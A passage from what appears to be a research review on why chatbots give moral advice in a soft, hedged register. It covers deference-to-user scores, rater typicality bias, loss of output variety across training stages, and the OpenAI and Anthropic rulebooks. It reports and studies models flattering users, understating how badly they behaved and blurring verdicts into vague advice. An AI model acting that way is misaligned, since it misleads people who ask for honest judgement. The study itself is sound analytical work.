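A score of 0.5 means that a model doesn't, on balance, favour the person asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although GPT-5.6 Terra's wording was much more receptive than the other two models'. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so it gave the user the softer answer 12 percentage points more often than it gave it to "Person A".

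In the ELEPHANT tests, Llama 4 Scout excused both parties in 56% of the conflicts, which sounds far worse, but the two tests measure different faults. A model that excused everyone would fail Cheng and colleagues' test completely and still score a perfect 0.5 on Isley and colleagues', because it would be just as lenient towards "Person A". A good score on Isley and colleagues' test therefore rules out favouritism towards the user but not general leniency about wrongdoing.

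### How readers rated softer advice

Isley and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment to test whether people value receptive wording in moral advice. Each of the 200 participants read five posts. For each post, they first judged whether the poster was in the wrong, then saw two replies side by side, an original that found against the poster and a more receptive version with the same verdict. Half of the 100 originals were human comments and half were model answers. Participants rated the quality of both replies on a seven-point scale. They also said which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to and which author they would rather consult about their own problem, on scales from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the more receptive version).

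| Average advantage of the softer version | Human comments | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Poster more likely to listen | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Participant would rather consult the author | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Quality, among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong | 1.66 | 0.12 |

Sympathy for the poster doesn't explain why participants preferred the softer versions of human comments, because those who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred them at least as strongly. For model answers, the gain in that group's quality ratings was too small to distinguish from zero, though they still slightly favoured the softer versions on the other two questions.

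The most likely reason for the gap between the columns is that model answers are soft to begin with. Before rewriting, they were 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human comments. Across all 100 items, the advantage on the listening question shrank by 0.35 points for each additional standard deviation of receptiveness in the original. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.49 points, or nearly two-thirds of the gap on that question. This estimate is rough because Isley and colleagues fitted the trend to human and model items together, so the trend partly reflects the gap it is meant to explain.

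Softening the model answers made them 2.20 standard deviations more receptive, close to the 2.70 for human comments, but it made little difference to readers. If there is a ceiling, it is on how much readers appreciate softness, not on how soft the wording can be. Preference training could have brought models to this point by pushing them towards softness until raters stopped rewarding more of it, but models could also have reached it by imitating soft example answers.

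The large gain for human comments probably comes from more than receptiveness. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote those comments, and a strong model is likely to improve a hasty Reddit comment in several ways. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the versions may differ in fluency. Removing hostility may also account for much of the gain, since hostility has a weight of −0.351 in their receptiveness formula, against 0.107 for hedging. In one of the least receptive comments they print, the commenter tells a parent who is passing off a new dog as the old one to grow up.

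People's preference for a civil version of that comment is unsurprising, and it doesn't show how they would choose between Tom's two original answers, because the blunt one is curt but insults nobody. The experiment never made a model's answer blunter, or removed the hedges and kept the warmth, so developers can't learn from it which parts of the register readers would miss.

### Fixing the verdict before softening the words

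Even if models have little to gain from more softness, a developer would want to know whether it can be added safely. Isley and colleagues first tried a prompt that explained receptive wording and told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to keep whatever conclusion they would otherwise have reached. On 200 posts, Claude's deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Claude went from being 6 percentage points harder on users than on "Person A" to being 12 points easier on them.

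In their second method, the model writes its ordinary answer, then gets that draft back with an instruction to make the wording more receptive while keeping the verdict and the reasons. This raised receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, while each model's deference score rose by only about 0.01. Isley and colleagues did not test why settling the verdict first matters. One plausible reason is that a model generates each word based on the words before it, so an answer that opens with sympathy is more likely to reach a sympathetic verdict.

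How reassuring this is depends on what counts as the same verdict, and the judge ignored differences in severity. Isley and colleagues include a deliberately hard case in which one answer finds flatly against a poster who called a friend's opinion stupid, while the other calls him only slightly wrong and endorses much of his position. The judge counted these as the same verdict. The check on the reworded human comments also counted "you're in the wrong" and a softened version of it as the same. But people who ask whether they behaved badly often want to know how badly, because that decides whether they owe someone a quick text or a proper apology. The two-step method seems to stop a model from changing sides, but the model may still understate how badly someone behaved.

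### Bystanders and people in trouble

The participants in the experiment had not hurt anyone in these stories and were guessing what the poster would listen to. The poster might hear the kind opening and miss the criticism after it. Isley and colleagues accept that they measured stated preferences and expectations, not behaviour. To find out whether receptive advice helps, researchers would have to follow the people who asked for it and see whether they apologised or paid the money back. The research on human arguments doesn't settle this either, since a manner that makes good advice more persuasive presumably does the same for bad advice.

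The experiment also used only replies that reached a clear verdict against the poster. The earlier comparison of wording had a similar filter, which left about half of the 1,892 usable posts for each of the three proprietary models and 350 for Llama 4 Scout. The answers it removed included those that sided with the poster and those that offered advice on how to proceed but no verdict. Critics of the register worry most about advice without a verdict, where softening has replaced the judgement, and a defence of softly worded verdicts doesn't apply to it.

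Isley and colleagues left posts about abuse out of their experiment, so its results don't directly apply to the women in van Nuenen's study. The theory behind the experiment also fits these women poorly. Receptiveness is a way of handling disagreement, and Isley and colleagues can treat a poster as the other side of a disagreement because they assume that people who ask whether they were wrong would like to hear that they weren't. But a woman who wonders whether she may object to her husband monitoring her phone doesn't disagree with an adviser who tells her she may. The opposing view is her husband's, and an adviser who is receptive to it ends up suggesting couples counselling.

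## The case that raters' taste for familiar text sets the register

One theory is that the register comes from a preference among raters that has nothing to do with ethics. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar wording, partly because it is easy to read, and that training turns this mild preference into nearly uniform prose.

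Zhang and colleagues set out to explain mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give much the same answer every time. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. Earlier explanations mostly blamed the training algorithms or the reward models. Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the preference data, so even a perfect reward model would reproduce it. Their experiments involve jokes, poems, stories, simulated dialogues and simple questions with many right answers, so applying the theory to moral advice is an extrapolation.

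### A bonus for familiar wording

Zhang and colleagues split the reward for an answer y to a question x into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x).

The first part, r_true, is the answer's real quality. In the second part, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a pretrained model gives to that answer. It stands in for familiarity, because a model trained to predict a vast body of text gives high probabilities to similar text. The weight α is the strength of the typicality bias. If α is 0, raters care only about quality, and if it is positive, the more familiar of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

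Optimisation with a drift penalty β makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Putting the two-part reward into that expression adds a factor of exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the ratios between them. Suppose three answers are equally good and have starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With no typicality bias, training doesn't change these probabilities. When α/β is 1, the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. When α/β is 5, the exponent is 6, and the first answer's probability rises above 0.98.

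Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tiebreaker, which matters most when many answers would do. Reward models may fail to correct for it, since, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes, developers don't train them to recognise that several answers can each be good. But the bias also puts better answers at a disadvantage when they are less familiar. In the example, the rarest answer starts out one-sixth as likely as the most common one. Without the bias, it would need a quality lead of about 1.8β to become equally likely. With the bias, and α equal to β, it needs twice that.

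### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and tested whether the answer that was more predictable to a pretrained model also got the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the gap in predictability was one standard deviation, raters favoured the more predictable answer about 59% of the time. They also ran the test on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness, and got lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

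They then looked at four more preference collections, most of which have no separate score for correctness, and counted how often the preferred answer was the one to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The rate ranged from 52% to 62%, depending on the collection and the model, and was lowest for summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 did the rating in one of the four collections, so the pattern is not confined to people. These counts don't control for quality, so they are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test.

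Even that test holds only correctness constant. Of two equally correct answers, one may be clearer or better organised, and the clearer one may also be easier to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had a similar problem when they tried to build pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They made the less predictable stories by having the model sample words more randomly, or by choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories. When they rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. But three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, including one that describes a clock as a neon display and, a sentence later, as a metal ball, so it would be odd to call that preference a bias. Eight pairs are very few, but some of the α in HelpSteer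 could likewise reflect a preference for coherent text.

Raters also don't always prefer familiar text. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) scored fiction with a model trained on experts' preferences, and moderately predictable text often scored highest.

The estimate also can't be put straight into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total, so with β at 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The bonus is still substantial, since a gap of one standard deviation adds about 0.35 to the reward, which at the same β multiplies the odds of the more predictable answer by about 33. But the bonus goes to answers that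 are predictable word by word, and these aren't necessarily the most common kind of answer. A legal disclaimer, for example, is a rare reply to a question, but its wording is easy to predict once it has begun.

### From jokes to moral advice

The formula amplifies whatever is already likely under the starting model, whether hedged or blunt, and a good deal of online moral advice is blunt. If the pretraining text about broken promises mostly resembled the top comments on r/relationship_advice, a typicality bonus would make a chatbot tell Tom "Don't. You promised" even more reliably than the pretrained model would. The text as a whole is presumably milder, because the forum's voters reward certainty and pretraining also includes advice columns and counselling leaflets. Whether the mixture is blunt or hedged on balance is unknown.

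Van Nuenen lists the averaging of many sources as a possible cause of the models' manner. Averaging is easily confused with the sharpening that typicality would cause. Averaging would blend a blunt answer and a sympathetic one into something lukewarm, whereas sharpening would make the model give whichever was more common nearly every time.

So the theory predicts soft prose only if the model leans towards soft prose before preference training starts. The figures that Kumar and colleagues reported for Olmo-3-7B, which do concern personal advice, allow a rough check. If supportive and other replies are equally good, an exponent of 1.5 turns the 70% of supportive replies after fine-tuning into the 78% after preference optimisation, so a modest typicality bias could account for that last step. The same exponent applied to the pretrained model's 27% gives 18%. A taste for what the pretrained model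 found typical would have made supportive replies rarer, and the imitation of example answers had to reverse the balance first. (A plain liking for supportive replies would explain the last step just as well.)

This exposes an ambiguity in the theory. Zhang and colleagues use one symbol, π_ref, both for the model that represents familiarity and for the model from which training starts. They measured familiarity with pretrained models, but developers usually start preference training from a model that has already imitated example answers. If the two models differ, the optimum becomes

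π*(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × π_familiar(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Suppose the pretrained model hedges in 30% of its answers to Tom and the fine-tuned model in 90%, with quality equal and α/β at 1. If raters' sense of the familiar matches the fine-tuned model's probabilities, preference training raises the rate to about 99%. If it matches the pretrained model's, the rate falls to about 79%. The same taste for familiar text could therefore increase or reduce hedging. Raters who read chatbot answers all day may well come to find chatbot prose familiar, but the HelpSteer test was not designed to detect that.

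Pretrained models may also lean towards softness when they write as an assistant, even if they don't when continuing a forum thread. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three pretrained models to complete metaphors on five topics. With a bare prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its metaphors for time compared it to a river. If moral advice works the same way, the relevant starting point is how obliging helpers talk in the pretraining text, and they seldom scold people. The experiment covered only metaphors, though, and measured ideas more than tone.

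The theory seems to fit the consensus-sounding quality of the advice better than its hedging. Russo and colleagues found that models mostly appeal to the same values as forum commenters but concentrate on them much more heavily. Sharpening has this effect, since it keeps the popular items and gives them a larger share. But imitating a narrow set of example answers could do the same, and the study compared models with people, not with the models' own pretrained versions.

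### Where in training variety disappears

If raters' taste were the main cause of uniform answers, variety should fall mostly during preference training. In their own test, Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3 70B continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The pretrained model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety in absolute terms, although each stage roughly halved the score.

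Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities. On the poems, this kept about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety even after preference training, so the training had not removed the model's range. They did not test the remedy on moral advice. Its success doesn't identify what caused the loss of variety, because it also restored variety to the model trained only by imitation.

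Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through two lines of training, Think and Instruct, that use the same methods on different data. They measured variety by drawing 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and calculating how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's variety.

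| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think line imitated about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, and little variety remained for preference training to remove. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and imitated a broader mix of examples. It regained some variety, much of which preference training then removed. Models that skipped both imitation and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the stage at which variety disappears, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the loss on any one stage.

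Some of their tasks come close to moral advice. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of value, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. The Instruct line's answers became more alike in both the positions they took and how they expressed them. But the range of vocabulary held steady or grew across the tasks, so the models were saying much the same thing in varied words. This convergence is therefore poor evidence about register in particular. A GPT model also judged some of the pairs in the Instruct line's preference data, so that line's 23% drop can't measure the taste of human raters.

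*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) blames preference training for making a model's answers more alike. Liu tested Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral, and measured the share of factual questions on which ten sampled answers all amounted to the same answer. The share was zero for the pretrained model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference optimisation. But the average number of distinct answers out of ten fell about as much in fine-tuning (from 9.28 to 8.63) as in preference optimisation (from 8.63 to 8.01). Liu also found almost none of this loss of variety in a smaller Tulu 3 model, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied on some tasks.

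The evidence for an early loss is stronger on open-ended questions. Fortier and colleagues took 50 answers to each of 100 such questions from four Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models. They found that the answers already read like paraphrases of one another after fine-tuning, and that preference training made them only slightly more alike. In a separate experiment, they tried to add new metaphors through the fine-tuning examples. A single example of a metaphor the model already favoured raised its frequency to between 48% and 92%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, but the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when given five to seven copies of it.

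Real training sets can repeat a pattern far more often than that. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A phrase like "it is completely understandable to feel torn" could likewise come from example answers, even if no rater ever preferred it.

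### Predictable without being common

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested how predictable the prose itself was. They generated very short stories with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training, then used the other family's pretrained model to measure how surprising each story was per token. Compared with stories from the pretrained OLMo-2 model, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising after fine-tuning and 7.0% less surprising after preference optimisation. For Zephyr, the figures were 24.9% and 24.0%.

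Nearly all of the change thus came from imitation, and preference training slightly reversed it. For these stories, at least, that counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which preference training rewards text that a pretrained model scores as typical. Preference training did still change the prose. Each family's fully trained model predicted the stories written after that stage better than those written before it, which suggests a shift towards a house style that was no easier for outside models to predict. This is less certain for Zephyr, because the fully trained model was scoring its own stories.

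A house style need not resemble ordinary human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had pretrained models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. It then compared the continuations with a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing tested, the post-trained versions shared less exact wording with the collection than the pretrained ones did. The difference was weakest for opinion pieces, which are probably the nearest of the five to moral advice.

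This is a problem for the theory if "typical" means common in human text. It is less of a problem if "typical" means predictable word by word, which is what Zhang and colleagues measured. The words that follow "many people value both" are fairly easy for a model to predict, whereas a forum commenter's next insult is harder. A bonus for predictable wording might therefore favour stock reassurance and official phrasing even if most advice is blunt. No one seems to have tested this on moral advice. A fairly simple test would be to score blunt and soft versions of the same verdict for predictability and see whether the difference accounts for raters' choices.

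### Whether model judges acquire the taste

When models replace human raters, a preference for predictable text could reinforce itself. Training would make a model's writing more predictable, the same model would then rate predictable writing more highly as a judge, and the next model would learn from those ratings.

Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this by having every version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They estimated how far each judge's choice shifted towards a story as the story became more predictable, holding length fixed. On the question of which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point over its pretrained version's. With only ten writing prompts the estimate is loose, but they put the upper limit at about 5 points for the pairs with the widest gaps. The judges were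 at least paying attention, since all of them reliably preferred an intact story to the same words in random order. (When the question was which story was more creative, one of Zephyr's judges chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.)

Nik Khah and Bahreini could not remove one confound. Each pair contained stories from two different stages of training, so the more predictable story usually also came from the more heavily trained model, and a preference for better-trained models could have masked a shift in taste. They claim only that they did not find the shift they were looking for.

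The result makes the feedback loop less likely for small models that judge fiction. It doesn't test the claim about people, because the main experiment had no human raters and a model can learn to write what raters like without learning to judge as they do. It also doesn't rule out a preference for predictable text that existed before preference training. OLMo-2's pretrained judge slightly favoured predictable stories, by 2 or 3 points on an average pair, though Zephyr's did not. The result doesn't apply to reward models either, because one that did its job well would learn the raters' typicality bias.

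## The case that developers' rules and example answers set the register

The register may come from developers' rules and example answers rather than from raters' taste. Companies write down how they want their models to answer, give those instructions to the people and models that compare answers, and choose the example answers that a model imitates before preference training. A rater who prefers the longer of Tom's two answers may just be following the guidelines. This explanation would fit the finding that small models' stories became more predictable mainly through imitation. It also implies that a company could get a different register from the same raters by rewriting its rules and examples.

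### What raters are told

In 2025 Business Insider described leaked project documents from Google and Meta that told contractors to flag or rewrite "preachy" answers. This instruction could easily produce hedging, even though it doesn't ask for it. A rater applying it to Tom's two answers may well decide that "you must turn the ticket down" is preachy and choose the numbered list. Another rater might find "the role of honesty in the maintenance of trust" preachier than any command. The word "preachy" allows either judgment, and it describes how an answer comes across, whatever the merits of its verdict. If a company also trains on the contractors' rewrites, the rule reaches the model through example answers too.

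Raters apply such rules under time pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes The Guardian's account of a Google rater who had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Fortune (2023) reported that contractors on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had to apply "convoluted instructions" on deadline, often on subjects they had no expertise in. A tired rater can judge whether an answer sounds preachy faster than whether it is right about a marriage. Time pressure may well therefore give rules about tone more weight than rules about substance, though neither report includes data on which answers the raters chose.

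### What the rulebooks ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI published the first version in May 2024, it said that it intended to use the document to guide the researchers and trainers who produce preference data, and that parts of it came from guidance already in use for that purpose.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer moral questions by presenting context, such as laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, "without taking a stance". It gave the example of whether euthanasia should be legal. Models should still say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and they should avoid false neutrality and excessive qualification where there is no moral ambiguity. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a model should reply "Yes, of course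 they should!" OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives as a reason for the general rule that the company does not want to adjudicate morality.

Tom's question falls somewhere between the examples of euthanasia and tall athletes, so raters could cite the same document for either answer. One who applied the general rule would favour the list of considerations, while one who thought that nobody seriously defends faking an illness to get out of a promise would favour the blunt answer.

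A different passage matters more for the women in van Nuenen's study. One of OpenAI's examples concerns a user whose feelings have changed and who seems to be asking whether a relationship is over. The approved reply invites the user to think back to when things started to change, and OpenAI commends it for supporting autonomy in big life decisions. The rejected reply begins "Honestly? Yes." and tells the user to move on. That reply is rash because it treats the question itself as proof that the relationship is over. But OpenAI offers no third reply that leaves the decision with the user and also says plainly that they are free to go. A rater could learn from this pair to respect autonomy, or merely to avoid anything that sounds like a verdict. The example closely matches the rule OpenAI announced in August 2025, that ChatGPT should help people weigh up a break-up without answering for them.

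Examples can also teach a manner that the rule doesn't mention. In the section against lying, a user who cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The rejected reply promises that she will, and the lesson is that models shouldn't tell white lies. The approved reply opens with sympathy and continues, "Navigating a situation where trust has been compromised is rarely straightforward", which doesn't say that the user cheated. It then offers general insights, communication strategies and a chance to talk about feelings. A blunter reply, such as "I can't know, and she may not", would have been just as honest.

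This is perhaps the best evidence in the document that example answers set the register, because OpenAI used a reply in exactly the disputed register to illustrate a rule about something else. But it shows only what the company approved, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Whoever drafted the reply may also have been imitating chatbots, which had been writing like this for years. If so, the example would not have caused the register.

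### How a rule about errors produces hedges

The Spec's advice on uncertainty ranks five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How often a model should hedge also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

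confident: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

hedged: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The confident answer always scores higher when p is above 0.5, and giving no answer is best when p is below it, so hedging never wins. If a confident mistake loses 5 points instead of 2, the confident answer's expected score becomes 7p − 5, and hedging is the best choice whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.8. A company that badly wants to avoid confident mistakes would therefore reward a good deal of hedging, even if it never asked for more of it.

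OpenAI wrote the ranking with factual questions in mind, and a moral question may have no agreed answer to check against. The company also tells models to present an opinion as subjective, not as uncertain. For example, "I think you should go, though that's my view of what friends owe each other" marks the advice as an opinion without admitting ignorance. But the same section calls for more explicit uncertainty when the stakes are high, as they are in most accounts of abuse. A rater who applied that advice to a controlling marriage would reward caution where van Nuenen's critics of the register least want it.

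### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training partly by having Claude write example conversations and rank possible answers in light of the document. The rater applying the written rules is therefore often a model, and any preferences of its own affect the ratings along with those rules.

On contested questions, Anthropic asks for much the same restraint as OpenAI. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic compares the role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. The comparison is about fairness, but a model could presumably also pick up the way judges and civil servants write. The restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with abortion,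 and Anthropic adds that it doesn't excuse false balance.

Anthropic addresses vagueness more explicitly than OpenAI does. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which allows compassionate framing but generally rules out deliberately vague answers. It also counts needless caveats and unrequested moralising as faults. Claude could follow this guidance and still show the receptive independence that Isley and colleagues recommend, but an answer to Tom that ended with vague remarks about what the commitment means to him would violate it.

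The two documents also differ in form. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's principles are rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Raters can check fairly mechanically whether an answer took a stance, but they must use more of their own judgement to decide whether it shows good character. A less specific document therefore leaves more room for raters' taste.

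Both companies have warned in writing against some of the faults that critics find in the register, but it persists. The main judge rated nearly all the replies that Kumar and colleagues collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as soothing and supportive. Neither rulebook forbids that. But the companies behind the three models have separate rulebooks, and their models gave advice in much the same manner. Perhaps the rules agree on the points that shape the register. Otherwise the similarity must have a common cause outside any one rulebook, such as similar contractors, models that learn from one another's text, or the shared taste that Zhang and colleagues propose.

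### The Model Spec from 2024 to October 2026

OpenAI followed the original Model Spec with five more versions in 2025 and two in 2026, making eight in all. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), provides this history and the most detailed comparison of the latest two versions.

The 2024 version of OpenAI's rules told models not to try to change anyone's mind. By February 2025 the rules also had a section on being approachable, which described a warm, empathetic and helpful default style, and one on formatting, which covered details such as neat bullet points. So a written instruction for warmth existed well before most of the models in these studies came out. By August 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, the style section told models to love humanity, be warm, use Markdown (a simple code for headings and lists) and keep spoken answers short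 and conversational.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance and deliberately left many details of style and personality unspecified so that users' preferences can determine them.

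Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update keeps the rule that models should approach questions objectively by default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from a guess about what the user would like to hear. The new text also includes a warning against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The warning appears in a passage about users who want to learn a skill, so it seems to be aimed at least as much at over-eager tutoring as at moralising.

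The new examples still tend to leave decisions to the user. In one that 日本時事新聞 describes, a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing both count as violations. The approved reply is to ask whether the user intends an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. Asking is sensible when the decision is about a cake, but the reply about the failing relationship takes the same approach, and a question may not be enough there.

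Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never just a style to be retired. His objection shows why it is hard to call any of this "style guidance". "Be warm" can mean that a model should use kind words or that it should care what happens to the person reading them, but a rater can see only the words.

The revision also creates a rough natural experiment on whether written style rules or raters' taste produced warm answers full of lists. If the rules did, models trained under the new Spec should write fewer such answers when users haven't asked for that style. If raters' taste did, the style should persist, and might even become more common now that the rules leave more to raters' preferences. The test is rough because OpenAI changes much else between models and may still use old example answers. The company is also trying out new training methods, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI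 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Verdicts before and after fine-tuning

Chatbot training seems to change verdicts as well as wording. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies of what models decide or advise in moral dilemmas. Study 1 compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a cost-benefit calculation conflicted with a moral rule, they favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

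Study 2 again found the bias towards inaction, along with a tendency to answer "no" that people didn't share. In the preprint, Cheung and colleagues list GPT-4o as the one exception. A model with this tendency might answer "no" both to "Should I keep my promise?" and, in a separate chat, to "Should I break my promise?", giving the same person opposite advice. To separate the two biases, researchers have to word some questions so that "no" means taking action. Study 3 found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

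In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models for use as chatbots. This is good evidence that pretraining text alone doesn't explain the biases. It isn't evidence about register, because a model can give the same answer, "no", in one word or after three paragraphs of sympathy.

It does complicate van Nuenen's argument, however. Leaving a husband is an action and staying is not, so a model biased towards inaction would recommend leaving less often even if it were free to speak bluntly. Some of the restraint that van Nuenen describes as a limit on what models may say could be a bias in what they conclude. OpenAI's October 2025 rules do make inaction the default, but only when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict, and only for the model's own actions. No one seems to have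 tested whether such caution also affects models' advice about what other people should do.

Findings about verdicts also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' choices, and argued that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements did not hold. Cheung and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as part of their finding, and PsyPost reports that both biases appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. But the size of either bias probably shouldn't be generalised to long, open-ended conversations where nobody asked for a yes or no.

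### Chatbots and the status quo

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (October 2026) reports a study that found a related bias in policy advice. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo asked six chatbots about trade-offs between climate policy and other goods. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

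Across all the scenarios, the chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. ScholarPeer also gives an average odds ratio of 7.5, but those percentages imply a ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). Both ratios indicate a large effect, and the higher one probably comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario, which usually gives a higher ratio than pooled percentages do.

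The 28,800 responses come from only 24 scenarios built on four topics, with trade-offs ranging in size from 1% to 100%. The chatbots showed no strong status quo bias when they gave advice on recipes or home heating, so the bias they showed elsewhere isn't a general reluctance to recommend change. In the turbine example, a chatbot that answered "no" to everything would reject both the new pause and its repeal, so that pair of prompts can't distinguish a preference for existing policy from the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

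The study tested finished chatbots, so the results don't show which stage of training is responsible. The results also aren't about hedging, since a model can defend an existing policy with complete confidence.

### Grammar before and after fine-tuning

*Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025) found that models with assistant training use many more nominalizations than people do, while Llama models without it write more like people. The gap was wider for present participial clauses, such as "leaving her without help" in "you would be cancelling late, leaving her without help", which models with assistant training used at 2 to 5 times the human rate. The researchers gave models the opening of a human text, asked for a continuation and compared its grammar with what the human had written next. The texts included news, fiction and academic writing but no replies to people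 facing moral problems.

Comparing a pretrained model with a finished assistant also combines the effects of every training stage in between. Meta trained Llama 3, for example, in several rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation. Many of the example answers were the model's own outputs, which a reward model had picked as the best of several attempts, so they already reflected raters' preferences before the model learned to imitate them. Even a researcher with a copy of the model from after each stage couldn't attribute the whole change during supervised fine-tuning to the people who wrote example answers.

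Olmo-3-7B picked up most of its supportive manner from example answers, which favours the view that examples, rather than raters' taste, set the register. But the same problem applies here, because those examples also came largely from other models, and raters may have shaped those models' prose years earlier.

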